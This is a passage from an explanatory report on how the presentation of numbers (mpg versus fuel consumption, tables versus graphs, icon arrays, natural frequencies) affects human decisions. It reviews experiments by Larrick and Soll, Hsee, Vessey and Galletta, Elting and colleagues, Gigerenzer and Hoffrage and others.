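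People who take a shortcut may know a better method, but others may not realise they need one. Christiaens and colleagues cite research suggesting that decision-makers tend to use only the information displayed, in the format shown, and often ignore information they would have to convert.

Americans, for example, usually measure fuel efficiency in miles per gallon (mpg). A car that does *m* mpg uses 100/*m* gallons every 100 miles. Replacing a 10 mpg car with a 20 mpg car therefore saves 5 gallons every 100 miles, by reducing fuel use from 10 gallons to 5. Replacing a 25 mpg car with a 50 mpg car saves only 2 gallons, by reducing it from 4 to 2, even though the increase in mpg is much larger.

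Larrick and Soll (2008) called the mistaken belief that fuel savings are proportional to the increase in mpg the "MPG illusion", and tested it in three experiments. In the first, 77 students imagined someone who drove 10,000 miles a year and ranked five changes of car by how much fuel they would save:

| Change of car | Increase in mpg | Gallons saved per 10,000 miles | Correct rank | Students' average rank |
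|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 to 50 mpg | 16 | 94.1 | 3 | 1.18 |
| 18 to 28 mpg | 10 | 198.4 | 1 | 1.95 |
| 42 to 48 mpg | 6 | 29.8 | 5 | 3.29 |
| 16 to 20 mpg | 4 | 125.0 | 2 | 3.73 |
| 22 to 24 mpg | 2 | 37.9 | 4 | 4.86 |

Sixty per cent of the students ranked the changes exactly by the increase in mpg, and 10% ranked them by the percentage increase. Only one student (1%) got the order right.

In the second experiment, 74 students said how much they would pay for more efficient versions of a $20,000 car that did 15 mpg. Their average offers rose in a straight line with mpg. Compared with the value of the fuel saved, they offered too little for cars that did 19 or 25 mpg and too much for one that did 55.

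In the third experiment, 171 adults had to help a town save as much fuel as possible by choosing between two plans. The first plan would replace 100 vehicles that got 15 mpg with vehicles that got 19, and the second would replace 100 that got 34 mpg with vehicles that got 44. Each vehicle covered 10,000 miles a year, so the first plan would save 14,035 gallons a year and the second 6,684. Only 25% of people who saw the figures in mpg alone chose the first plan, compared with 64% of those who also saw them in gallons per 100 miles.

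This is strong evidence that format matters. The second group saw nothing that the first group couldn't have worked out by division, and the stated goal left no room for personal taste. Still, 36% of the second group chose the worse plan. They could also see the mpg figures, so they might have done better with gallons alone. (Whether doing some of the arithmetic for readers also explains the benefit of natural frequencies, which are counts such as "80 of the 100 ill people", is a matter of dispute.)

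People make a similar mistake with averages. Gamliel and Peer (2015), in *Consumers' Overestimation of Average Fuel-Efficiency*, found that people estimated a car's overall mpg by taking the simple average of its city and highway figures. For a car that gets 20 mpg in the city and 40 on the highway, that average is 30. But driving 100 miles in each setting takes 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 gallons, so the car actually gets 26.7 mpg. Showing fuel consumption instead of mpg, or alongside it, didn't fully eliminate the error.

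Designers who switch to fuel consumption still have to choose a distance. In a study described in *Sticky issue with numbers fuels gas mileage confusion* (2015), consumers chose more efficient cars when researchers emphasised gallons per 10,000 miles. Saving 2 gallons per 100 miles is the same as saving 200 gallons per 10,000 miles, but people who take numbers at face value may find 200 more impressive. Whether the larger number improved decisions is less clear than in the town experiment, because some buyers reasonably care more about space or comfort than about fuel. Choosing a more efficient car is an improvement only if the buyer would otherwise have undervalued the savings.

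The US fuel-economy label now includes a measure of fuel consumption, a change Columbia Business School describes as a direct response to research on the MPG illusion. But the benefit to buyers may be small. *The Welfare Effects of Misperceived Product Costs* found evidence of the illusion in a survey of people's beliefs about fuel costs, but estimated that it reduced welfare by less than $4 per new vehicle. This is compatible with the large effects in Larrick and Soll's experiments, which used comparisons where mpg was misleading. A real buyer who misjudges the savings loses nothing unless the mistake changes which car they buy.

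### Evaluability

Someone may also read a number correctly without knowing whether it is good or bad. Hsee (1996) argued in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* that people who judge an option alone give little weight to features that are hard to evaluate without a comparison.

In one of Hsee's experiments, students imagined shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller one. Students who saw only one offered more for the smaller one, an average of $24 compared with $20 for the larger. People can recognize a torn cover as a defect without seeing a second dictionary, but few know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary.

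In another experiment, 202 students priced CD players. One player held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, while the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. The students knew that lower distortion meant better sound. Those who saw both players offered more for the one with better sound, while those who saw only one offered more if it held 20 discs. But when students also learned that most players had distortion between 0.002% and 0.012%, they offered more for the player with better sound whether they saw one player or both.

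Judging an option alone is therefore not a clear case of complete information. The usual range of distortion and the distortion of a second player would each be new information. Without either, even an ideal reader would have to guess how good 0.01% distortion is. Students who priced only one player also could not choose the worse one.

Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than one with the same 24 plus 7 more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk, reports that researchers repeated several of the 1998 studies with 403 people and found the same kind of effect in each, though in one study it was less than half as large as before.

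Missing information explains this less convincingly, because people who saw the larger set knew it had 31 usable pieces. But the inconsistency is still between groups, and people who could see both sets did not have to choose between them from memory.

Evaluability could produce a true format effect if readers had all the facts but couldn't easily compare them. For example, an online shop might describe each CD player on a separate page. Shoppers could find every figure, but they would have to remember the first player's distortion while they looked up the second's.

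### Working memory and learned patterns

*Working memory* is the limited store in which people keep information while using it. If related figures are far apart, readers have to hold one in memory while they look for the other. They may also have to remember intermediate results, such as the largest difference found so far in the bank table. If they forget one, they have to start again or guess.

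Speier and colleagues used this idea to predict when cognitive fit should fail. A table should be better than a graph for a moderately difficult symbolic task. But as the task becomes more complex, readers will eventually be unable to manage the calculations and will start judging by eye, and then a graph should be better. Interruptions should make this happen sooner, partly because they can make people forget what they were holding in memory. In their experiment, interruptions improved performance on simple tasks and worsened it on complex ones. Graphs, unlike tables, reduced the effects of interruptions.

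Umanath and Vessey (1991), in *Presentation of Multiattribute Data*, asked people to predict bankruptcies from tables, graphs or schematic faces (simple drawings whose features represent the data). Adding variables that were essentially distractions made performance significantly worse with tables but not with faces. This would be expected if people take in a face as a whole but have to remember figures from a table one by one. However, cognitive fit theory can explain why faces did better overall, because the task called for a general impression of each company.

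How much people can hold in working memory depends on what they already know. A *schema* is a learned pattern that lets someone treat several pieces of information as one. In Larkin and Simon's example, a chess expert uses a schema to spot an open file.

Schemas may also influence which facts people use. In *Does Evidence Presentation Format Affect Judgment?*, people predicted marathon times from runners' age, past performance, training and motivation. They saw this information in one of eight formats: a table, a short text, a longer life story or one of five kinds of bar graph. Their accuracy and the weight they gave each kind of information differed between formats. A life story might be more likely than a table to remind readers of people they know who trained hard. But the life story was also longer, so schemas aren't the only possible explanation.

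Because people have learned different schemas, the best format may depend on the person, which this report calls *person fit*. For example, many Europeans are used to litres per 100 kilometres and many Americans to miles per gallon. If the question is whether a car is economical, each group may do better with the measure it knows, which would be a crossover interaction. But if the question is which of two car replacements would save more fuel, both groups should do better with litres per 100 kilometres, because they only have to subtract. So whether knowledge produces a crossover can depend on the task.

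Familiarity can also mislead. With prices, distances and exam marks, an increase of 10 is twice as large as an increase of 5, whatever the starting point. People who reason the same way about mpg will fall for the illusion, and years of reading mpg figures may not correct the mistake.

### Slower, less accurate or biased

The theories predict different kinds of harm from an unsuitable format:

| Explanation | Time | Accuracy | Possible remedy |
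|---|---|---|---|
| Poor cognitive fit | Longer | The same or lower | Use a format that matches the task |
| Easier strategy | Often shorter | Lower if the shortcut omits something important | Raise the stakes or make the careful strategy easier |
| Numbers used as displayed | Little change | Biased in a predictable direction | Do the conversion for the reader |
| Poor evaluability | Little change | Biased towards features that are easy to judge | Show the usual range or another option |
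| Overloaded working memory | Longer, unless people give up | Lower, especially on complex tasks | Put related facts together |
| Missing or misleading schema | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader | Teach the format or use a familiar one |

Averaging people's estimates can reduce ordinary inaccuracy, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. If people reading a graph estimate the £430 withdrawal a few pounds too high or too low, their average may still be about right. Averaging didn't help Larrick and Soll's students, because most of them made the same mistake. But an observer who knows about a consistent mistake can correct it, such as the belief of the reader in the car-park example that a wide interval meant a safe night.

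More than one theory can explain the same mistake. Someone who chooses the wrong plan for the town's vehicles may not realise that they need to convert the mpg figures, or they may realise it and not bother. Paying for correct answers could help distinguish these explanations, because a reward should encourage people to do a calculation they know about but may not help people who don't know they need one.

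Measuring time as well as accuracy also helps, because researchers can't tell from accuracy alone whether people found a format easy or struggled to reach the right answer.

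## Experiments with tables, graphs and icons

Wilson and Addo (1994), in *The Joint Effects of Interactions between Data Display and Task Variables*, describe two of the early experiments that gave conflicting answers about tables and graphs. Schwartz and Howell (1985) asked people to make decisions while tracking a hurricane. Under time pressure, people made better final decisions with graphs than with tables, but the format made no difference when they could take their time. In Remus (1987), people solving a production-scheduling problem did better with tables when the data varied little and better with graphs when the data varied more.

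Bačić and Henry say that cognitive fit theory, which matches tables to symbolic tasks and graphs to spatial ones, explains a series of studies that had seemed to conflict. This is weak evidence for the theory, because whoever sorted the studies already knew their results. The theory also does not easily account for the hurricane and scheduling experiments, because they varied task difficulty, not whether the task asked for exact values or trends.

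### The first test of cognitive fit

In *Cognitive Fit*, Vessey and Galletta tested the theory on 128 MBA students, who answered questions about the bank deposits and withdrawals described earlier. Students did markedly better on symbolic questions when they used the table, which was the matching format.

Vessey and Galletta also found that students did somewhat better when their skills suited both the format and the task, with a weaker effect when their skills suited only the task. Both effects were small compared with the effect of matching the format to the task. Many students understood that different formats suit different tasks, but they generally preferred tables to graphs and symbolic questions to spatial ones.

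Vessey and Galletta concluded that giving individual managers the displays they want would do little for the speed or quality of their work, and that designers should instead find out what tasks managers face and choose formats to suit them. The evidence for matching formats to tasks is stronger than the evidence against matching them to individuals. The participants were MBA students, who are probably all fairly comfortable with figures, and testing people whose skill varies little can't show how much skill matters among the general public.

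The theory did less well on spatial questions. According to Wilson and Addo, response times followed the predicted pattern, but students answered spatial questions more accurately with tables than with graphs. If the two formats were equally good, chance would produce such a large difference less than once in 2,000 experiments. Yet Coll (1992) asked very similar kinds of question and found that, as the theory predicts, people were more accurate with tables on symbolic questions and with graphs on spatial ones.

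Vessey and Galletta suspected that their spatial questions had been too easy for graphs to show an advantage. Wilson and Addo followed this up by varying the type and the difficulty of the question separately. Every participant answered all four kinds of question, with a table and with a bar graph:

| Type | Difficulty | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Low | What is the quantity in period 2? |
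| Symbolic | High | What is the combined quantity in periods 1 and 7? |
| Spatial | Low | Which of periods 1 and 2 has the larger quantity? |
| Spatial | High | Which of periods 1, 3, 4 and 7 is closest to the midpoint between the highest and the lowest? |

It's easy to see why the simple spatial question might not favour a graph. If a table gives 310 for one period and 470 for the other, the reader needs no picture to tell which is larger. For the harder one, suppose the four quantities are 20, 45, 60 and 80. A reader of the table has to work out that the midpoint is 50 and then compare four distances from it. A reader of the graph can look for the bar that is about halfway up. (This works only if the answer is fairly clear. With 45 and 54 as the two candidates, the right answer is 54, and few people could see that from the bars.)

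Wilson and Addo found that the effect of the format depended on both the type of question and its difficulty, so knowing only that a task is "spatial" isn't enough to choose a format. They doubted that these two factors explained all the contradictions in earlier research.

### Maps that made decisions faster but worse

In *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making*, Dennis and Carte (1998) extended the theory to maps. Their 1995 conference paper, *Fitting Graphical DSS to Task Characteristics*, appears to describe the same experiment. Fifty-six graduate business students used mapping software to choose the best location for a fast-food restaurant, and earned rewards for good performance. Some saw the data on maps and others in tables. They could consider each region independently in one version of the task, but also had to consider neighbouring regions in the other.

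A small invented example shows how much this changes the problem. Each number is a region's population in thousands:

```
9  1  2
1  5  6
2  6  4
```

If customers come only from the restaurant's own region, the best site is the top left, with 9,000 people. If they also come from regions that share a side with it, the centre is better, with 19,000 people (5 + 1 + 1 + 6 + 6 thousand) compared with 11,000 (9 + 1 + 1 thousand) for the top left. An alphabetical list of regions makes the 9,000 easy to find, but the reader would have to look up which regions are neighbours. On a map with darker shading for larger populations, the cluster towards the bottom right stands out, but it may be hard to tell 9,000 people from 8,000.

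Students with maps made faster decisions than students with tables, whether or not neighbouring regions mattered to the task. Their decisions were more accurate when neighbouring regions mattered and less accurate when they didn't. This reversal in accuracy did not occur in Zhang's experiments with noughts and crosses.

The map users' speed was surprising, because converting information from an unsuitable format should take time. Dennis and Carte suggested that the students with maps had used a different method, and tested this in a second experiment with 63 students, who this time wrote down the information they used. Those with maps tended to use fewer pieces of information and were more likely to write a rough description such as "high" than a figure such as 95.

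In the first experiment, the software took six or seven seconds longer to show maps than tables, which might have discouraged students from looking up more information. The second experiment varied the delay independently of the format, and map users still tended to use less information.

So the students who had the wrong format for the task mostly judged by eye instead of working to convert it, and they finished early. This supports the theory that people respond to an awkward format by switching to an easier strategy. It also means that a manager who sees staff working faster with a new display can't conclude that the display suits the work.

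Later tests of cognitive fit had mixed results. Bačić and Henry count more than 50 papers that use the theory and say many support it, but for complex tasks they found mostly partial support or contradictory results. Experiments by Speier (2006) and by Teets, Tegarden and Russell (2010) gave partial support, while Frownfelter-Lohrke's (1998) work on financial statements contradicted the theory. In Umanath and Vessey's bankruptcy experiment, in which schematic faces did best, people did not do significantly better with graphs than with tables. Umanath and Vessey had expected graphs, but not tables, to help people combine the figures into an overall impression.

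### Whether a good fit saves effort

If a suitable format helps because it saves mental effort, people should report less effort when they use one, and those who report less effort should do better. Bačić and Henry tested both predictions with 68 business students. They put equally detailed data in the tables and graphs because critics had complained that earlier experiments had not done so.

Each student did four tasks, two with tables and two with graphs or in some other mixture that the researchers had balanced across the group. The simple symbolic task was to subtract a target from an actual figure for one place and month. The simple spatial task was to find the month with the highest combined figure for three firms. For the complex symbolic task, students used five balance-sheet items to decide which of six firms to invest in. For the complex spatial task, they had to identify which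 of six firms met two sets of financial conditions. (It's debatable whether checking firms against a list of conditions is a spatial task.)

After each task, students answered six questions about their effort on a scale from 1 to 7. The last two columns show how much better and faster they were with the format that the theory recommends:

| Task | Effort with table | Effort with graph | Gain in accuracy | Time saved |
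|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple spatial | 4.55 | 4.64 | None | 6 seconds |
| Simple symbolic | 4.44 | 4.78 | 24 points | 10 seconds |
| Complex spatial | 5.55 | 5.19 | 24 points | 21 seconds |
| Complex symbolic | 4.84 | 5.22 | 21 points | 33 seconds |

The three gains in accuracy were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gains so large. Only one of the time savings, the 33 seconds, was significant.

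In Bačić and Henry's experiment, a matching format seems to have saved a little effort on average, but 68 students were too few to show whether task complexity mattered. Bačić and Henry concluded too strongly that fit reduced effort only on complex tasks, because the differences in effort were significant only there. On symbolic tasks, the table saved 0.34 points of effort when the task was simple and 0.38 when it was complex. The smaller difference narrowly missed significance, and the larger one reached it only because they used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. When they tested directly whether complexity changed the effect of fit on effort, the result was not significant (P = 0.25).

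The relation between effort and performance is a bigger problem for the theory. Each extra point of reported effort went with about 10 more seconds on simple tasks and 25 more on complex ones, but effort did not predict accuracy. By a rough calculation, reduced effort explains less than half of the time saved on complex tasks and little of the gain in accuracy. The matching format reduced effort on these tasks by about 0.37 points, which at 25 seconds a point accounts for 9 of the 21 or 33 seconds saved. Based on the estimated effect of effort on accuracy, the same reduction would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point. Even an effect at the far end of the range of uncertainty would raise it by only 4 or 5 percentage points, while the actual gains were 21 and 24.

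One possible reason is that the questionnaire measured two different things. Only one of its six questions was about how difficult the choice was. The others were about things such as how carefully students had chosen and how hard they had thought. Students might report a lot of effort because the display was awkward, in which case they should make more mistakes, or because they were conscientious, in which case they should make fewer. Bačić and Henry also suggest that these tendencies may cancel out.

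Some people may also respond to a bad format by working harder, and others by giving up, as Dennis and Carte's map users apparently did. Average effort could then stay about the same while accuracy fell. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that matching formats improve performance, but it gives little support to the idea that they improve accuracy by saving effort.

### Physicians deciding whether to stop a trial

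Most of these experiments used students and exercises with a definite solution. In *Influence of data display formats on physician investigators' decisions*, Elting, Martin and colleagues (1999) studied 34 physicians who ran clinical trials at a cancer centre in Texas. Each physician looked at early results from four hypothetical trials comparing a conventional treatment with an investigational one, and decided for each trial whether to stop for an unplanned statistical analysis or enrol more patients.

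The physicians saw four trials, each in a different format: a table, a stacked bar graph, a pie chart and an icon array in which each patient was a small block. They believed that the trials were unrelated, but all four displays used the same numbers. One treatment had worked for 88% of patients and the other for 62%, with 50 patients in one group and 60 in the other. Only the labels changed, so the better treatment was sometimes the conventional one and sometimes the investigational one. None of the physicians noticed that the numbers were the same, and six remarked that the data were too different for a comparison of the displays to mean anything.

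Elting and colleagues counted stopping as the correct decision, because the difference between the treatments was so large:

| Display | Physicians who stopped | Physicians who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Icon array | 28 (82%) | 0 |
| Table | 23 (68%) | 21 |
| Pie chart | 19 (56%) | 5 |
| Stacked bar graph | 19 (56%) | 8 |

The abstract gives 43% for the bar graph, but this must be a mistake, because 14 correct decisions by the 34 physicians would be 41% and 15 would be 44%. The main text gives 56%, which is 19 correct decisions and agrees with the article's other totals. The 17 senior physicians made 71% of their 68 decisions correctly and the 17 junior ones made 60% of theirs, which is 48 + 41 = 89 correct decisions. The correct decisions for the four displays also add up to 89 if 19 were made with the bar graph.

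Physicians took about the same time with each display, between 34 and 37 seconds on average. Eight of them expressed contempt for the icons, although they decided "correctly" most often with that display. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?* (2025), by contrast, an array of 100 human figures was both the most popular graphic and the one participants most often read correctly.

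The differences among the four displays were significant overall (P = 0.03), but the difference between icons and tables was not (P = 0.17). Walker (1999), in *Influence of data display formats on decisions to stop clinical trials*, complained that the study's abstract gave the opposite impression. Elting and colleagues replied that they had planned the overall comparison in advance and that the study was too small to compare pairs of displays reliably.

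The published statistics also reveal how many physicians changed their minds. To compare icons with bars, Elting and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the people who decided differently with the two displays. If *b* physicians stopped only with icons and *c* stopped only with bars, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

The reported value of 4.8 and the difference b − c = 28 − 19 = 9 imply that b + c is 17, so 13 physicians stopped only with icons and 4 only with bars. These 17 physicians, half of the total, gave different answers to the same numbers.

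A physician who stopped in one case and continued in the other seems to have made a mistake in one of them, whether or not stopping was correct. One possible justification is that a physician might reasonably want stronger evidence for a treatment labelled new than for one labelled conventional, but Elting and colleagues found no sign that the labels affected decisions. A more serious limitation is that nobody saw the same display twice, so some of the 17 might have changed their answer even without a change of format.

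### Failure rates and the case for stopping

The tables came in two versions. Of the 15 physicians whose table gave failure rates, 14 stopped (93%). Of the 19 whose table gave success rates, 9 did (47%). The average of 68% for tables is misleading because neither version had a rate close to it.

The two versions contain the same facts, because success rates of 88% and 62% mean failure rates of 12% and 38%. Elting and colleagues attribute the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Another possibility is that physicians compared the rates as ratios. A failure rate of 38% is more than three times a rate of 12%, while a success rate of 88% is only 1.4 times a rate of 62%.

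The icons showed failures as well as successes, which gave them an advantage over the tables that gave only successes, but not over the tables that gave failures. But physicians did poorly with bar graphs and pie charts, which also showed failures, so showing failures can't fully explain why they did well with the icons.

It's also debatable whether stopping was the only defensible choice. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) explains that the more often researchers analyse a trial's results, the more likely they are to find a significant difference between treatments that are equally good. Pocock therefore advised researchers who plan up to ten analyses to stop only if a difference is significant at the 1% level. The difference in Elting and colleagues' data had a P value of 0.002, which meets that standard.

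However, the physicians didn't see a P value, and five asked for one. Some may also have followed the rule of never deciding about a trial from a single look at the data. Elting and colleagues concede that investigators who reason this way might not regard continuing the trial as an error.

Even if stopping was correct, it was correct for all four displays, so a physician who always stopped would have scored 100% without looking at the data. The icons may have helped physicians recognise a large difference, or they may have made any difference look alarming. Elting and colleagues would have needed some cases where the right decision was to continue to distinguish between these explanations, and they acknowledge that they couldn't test whether icons cause overreaction.

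### Faces and bars for a sore throat

Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Graphical Displays Used to Present the Benefits*, compared icons with bars in a much larger group. They recruited 1,760 adults through a Norwegian television programme about health and asked them to imagine having a sore throat. Participants rated how important it was to them to avoid the discomfort, the side effects of antibiotics, a recurrence, and the inconvenience of getting and taking the medicine. They then saw one of four displays of the benefits, or none, and said whether they would go to the doctor for antibiotics:

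| Display | Would go to the doctor |
|---|---|
| Happy and sad faces: share still ill on day 3 | 34.6% |
| Bar graph: share still ill on day 3 | 34.4% |
| Bar graph: share still ill on days 3 and 7 | 27.3% |
| Bar graph: average duration of symptoms | 19.7% |
| No information about the benefits | 22.7% |

The faces and the first bar graph both showed that 46% of people are still ill on day 3 with antibiotics and 66% without, and their results were almost identical. With about 360 people in each group, the true difference could be up to 7 percentage points in either direction, but a gap as large as the 26 points between icons and bars in Elting and colleagues' study is very unlikely.

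The graph of average duration gave different information, so its much lower figure isn't strictly evidence about format. It showed that symptoms last 63 hours with antibiotics and 79 without, and nobody could work out from these averages how many people are still ill on day 3. The choice of facts made a difference of 15 points, compared with almost none for the choice between faces and bars.

The right choice depended on the person, since someone who hates sore throats and doesn't mind side effects has more reason to seek treatment. Carling and colleagues therefore checked whether people's choices agreed with their ratings. The two agreed to some extent in every group, and the strength of the agreement did not differ significantly between the displays.

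Afterwards, everyone saw all four displays and more detailed information, and decided again. This time, only 22.3% said they would go to the doctor. If this second decision is the better guide to what people wanted, both the faces and the matching bar graph encouraged too many people to go. Antibiotics make the most difference on day 3, so a display of only that day's two percentages, however clear, makes them look more useful than they are over the whole illness.

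There are several possible reasons why icons beat bars among the physicians but not among the Norwegians. The physicians' displays divided the patients by treatment, outcome and prognosis, which gave eight numbers that are awkward to compare in stacked bars. The Norwegians had only two percentages to compare. The decisions were also very different, and with just 34 physicians, the physicians' result may be partly due to chance.

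### How large and consistent the effects are

Icon arrays remain a popular recommendation. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026), for example, argues for using them to explain the risk of broken bones, mainly because they improve understanding. Abukmail, Bakhit and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, reviewed 11 randomised trials, with 9,737 participants in total, on how to show people the likely course of an illness. They found no format that was consistently best. The percentages of correct answers in the main comparisons were:

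| Comparison | Subject | First format | Second format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon array and bar graph | Prostate cancer | 89% | 87% |
| | Breast cancer | 51% | 42% |
| | Multiple sclerosis | 91% | 64% |
| Icon array and table | Prostate screening, face to face | 80% | 74% |
| | Prostate screening, online | 60% | 75% |
| | Prostate cancer | 72% | 61% |
| | Breast cancer | 62% | 58% |
| Table and text | Prostate cancer | 61% | 64% |
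| | Breast cancer | 60% | 61% |
| | Ear infection | 85% | 72% |

(In the two trials on prostate screening, the icons came in addition to a table.)

The effect of icons thus ranged from a gain of 27 percentage points to a loss of 15. Abukmail and colleagues report no significant difference in any of the three comparisons with bar graphs. That is hard to reconcile with gaps of 9 points in a trial of 1,619 people and 27 points in a trial of 682, which would be unlikely to arise by chance if the groups were similar in size. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* (2024) describes what is apparently the same breast-cancer trial and says that icons did better, at least when they showed only two treatment options. It still agrees that there is no consensus on which format to use in which situation.

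The review also included only questions with a numerical answer, such as how likely an outcome was. These are mostly symbolic tasks, and cognitive fit theory doesn't predict that pictures will work better than numbers for them. Icons or graphs might do better on questions about which treatment is preferable or whether a difference is large.

Animated and interactive graphics have no clear advantage either. In the multiple-sclerosis trial, people understood static graphics better than animated ones. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (2024), a commentary on a larger review of health numbers, found too little evidence to recommend either kind.

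Effects on people's intentions were even less consistent. In the two trials on prostate screening, the format had no detectable effect on whether men intended to have the test, and in the trial on ear infections it didn't affect whether people would recommend antibiotics to a relative. But in a trial about colon cancer, people who saw curves of how many patients survive were more likely to choose preventive surgery over annual check-ups than people who saw curves of how many die. The share of questions they answered correctly was also 13 percentage points higher on average. Better understanding may have led them to choose surgery, or the word "survival" may have made it sound more appealing. We can't tell which group chose better without knowing how each person weighed the operation against the risk.

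## Experiments with probabilities and frequencies

Psychologists have also tested the effect of presenting numbers as counts of people instead of percentages. In most of these experiments, participants work out how likely a disease is after a positive screening test, a problem that doctors and patients face.

### One screening problem, worked twice

Suppose 1% of the women who attend routine breast screening have cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. If a woman's mammogram is positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

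With percentages, the reader needs Bayes' theorem, which takes five steps:

1. Subtract 1% from 100% to get the share of women without cancer, which is 99%.
2. Multiply 0.01 by 0.80 to get the share of all women who have cancer and test positive, which is 0.008.
3. Multiply 0.99 by 0.096 to get the share who don't have cancer but test positive, which is 0.095.
4. Add these two shares to get everyone who tests positive, which is 0.103.
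5. Divide 0.008 by 0.103 to get the answer, about 7.8%.

Now take 10,000 women. Of these, 100 have cancer, and 80 of the 100 test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 test positive. These are natural frequencies, and they leave only two steps:

1. Add 80 and 950 to get 1,030 positive tests.
2. Divide 80 by 1,030 to get about 7.8%.

If the question asks for "how many out of how many", the reader can stop at 80 out of 1,030 without dividing. The two versions contain the same information but are not computationally equivalent, because the writer of the frequency version has already done the subtraction and both multiplications. The reader also doesn't need to know that 100 of the 10,000 women have cancer, since the 80 and the 950 already reflect how rare it is.

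Adding the counts and dividing gives the right answer only if all the counts come from one group in which cancer is as common as it really is. It is also accurate to say that 800 of every 1,000 women with cancer test positive, as do 96 of every 1,000 women without it. But a reader who adds these counts and divides will wrongly conclude that 800 out of 896 women who test positive, or 89%, have cancer.

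### Sixty students and fifteen problems

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, tested the idea on 60 students at the University of Salzburg who didn't know Bayes' theorem. The students solved 15 problems, each in two versions a week apart. The problems used either percentages or counts, and gave either the three usual facts, as above, or just the two that matter most: how many women test positive, and how many both test positive and have cancer. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method.

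| Facts in the problem | Correct with percentages | Correct with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Three usual facts | 16% | 46% |
| Two most relevant facts | 28% | 50% |

The shorter calculation can't be the whole explanation. With two facts in percentages, students only had to divide 0.8% by 10.3%, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage accepted answers left as fractions. Yet students did much better with three facts in counts, even though they still had to add. The comparison is complicated, however, because the versions with percentages asked for the chance that one woman had cancer, while those with counts asked how many women in a new group had it.

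Many of the wrong answers came from two mistakes. When students saw the three usual facts as percentages, 69 of their answers were correct, but in 67 they gave the test's detection rate, which is 80% in the mammogram problem. In another 30 they subtracted the false-positive rate from the detection rate, which gives 70.4%. Both answers are far too high, but in an earlier study by Eddy (1982), 95 out of 100 doctors also put the chance of cancer between 70% and 80%.

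In a second experiment, 15 students each worked on 72 problems, all in percentages. Half of the problems described the chances for one person, and half described shares of a group, such as "80% of women with breast cancer". The students correctly answered 66 of the 540 problems about one person and 60 of the 540 about groups. Describing groups instead of individuals did not help when the numbers were percentages.

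### How much natural frequencies help

*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) presented early results from a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. Natural frequencies helped on average, but less when both the probability and frequency versions came with a picture or gave only the most relevant facts. The final version of the meta-analysis, from 2017, covered 35 papers. About 4% of people solved the problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, according to *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* (Binder, Krauss and colleagues, 2018).

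Both figures are well below those from Salzburg. Practice may be one reason, because the Salzburg students solved 30 problems in two sessions totaling about two hours.

Visual aids raised both averages, to 26% for probabilities and 47% for natural frequencies, according to McDowell and Jacobs's estimates as reported in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026). However, the effect of visual aids on probability problems varies a lot. In *Effects of visualizing statistical information*, diagrams raised the share of correct answers only from 2% to 6% with probabilities, but from 26% to 51% with natural frequencies.

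Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2021) also measured speed in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*. Each of 111 medical students solved four problems, each in a different version, two as text and two as tree diagrams without the text. In the frequency tree, 10,000 women split into 100 with cancer and 9,900 without, and each group splits again by test result, so the 80 and the 950 both appear in the bottom row. The probability tree has percentages on its branches, which the reader still has to multiply.

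| Version | Correct | Median time, all answers | Median time, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, text | 6% | 4 min 36 s | 9 min 59 s |
| Probabilities, tree | 22% | 5 min 0 s | 5 min 47 s |
| Natural frequencies, text | 42% | 4 min 36 s | 4 min 13 s |
| Natural frequencies, tree | 60% | 2 min 56 s | 2 min 55 s |

The median time students spent was the same for the text with probabilities and the text with frequencies. Students who solved the probability text took far longer than the others, but their median comes from only about seven answers.

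Real diagnoses often involve more than one test or more than one possible disease. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, gave 64 advanced medical students four such problems to solve without calculators. On average, they solved 7% with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies. The difference was greatest for a problem in which a mammogram could be positive, negative or unclear, where 1% of answers were correct with probabilities and 59% with natural frequencies.

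In one of the other problems, women had an ultrasound scan as well as a mammogram. In the frequency version, 76 of the 80 women with cancer and a positive mammogram also had a positive scan, as did 38 of the 950 women with a positive mammogram but no cancer. The chance of cancer after two positive results is therefore 76 out of 114, or 67%. But the two versions did not give quite the same information. The probability version gave the scan's accuracy for women with and without cancer in general, so students had to assume that it was the same for women who already had a positive mammogram. The frequency version gave the scan results for those women directly. The missing information may therefore explain some of the difference on problems with several tests, though it can't explain the result for unclear mammograms.

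Brief teaching greatly improved students' results. Hoffrage and colleagues gave 78 other students a two-page explanation of the simple mammogram problem and then tested them on two of the harder ones. Among students who had learned to use Bayes' theorem, 18% and 22% solved the two problems. Among those who had learned to turn probabilities into frequencies, 40% solved each, and among those who worked with frequencies throughout, 73% and 81% did.

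Natural frequencies also help experienced doctors. In an earlier study that Hoffrage and colleagues describe, 24 doctors used probabilities to estimate the chance that a person with a positive test had colon cancer, and only one came close to the right answer of about 5%. When another 24 doctors were given natural frequencies, 16 gave the right answer.

### Why three quarters still fail

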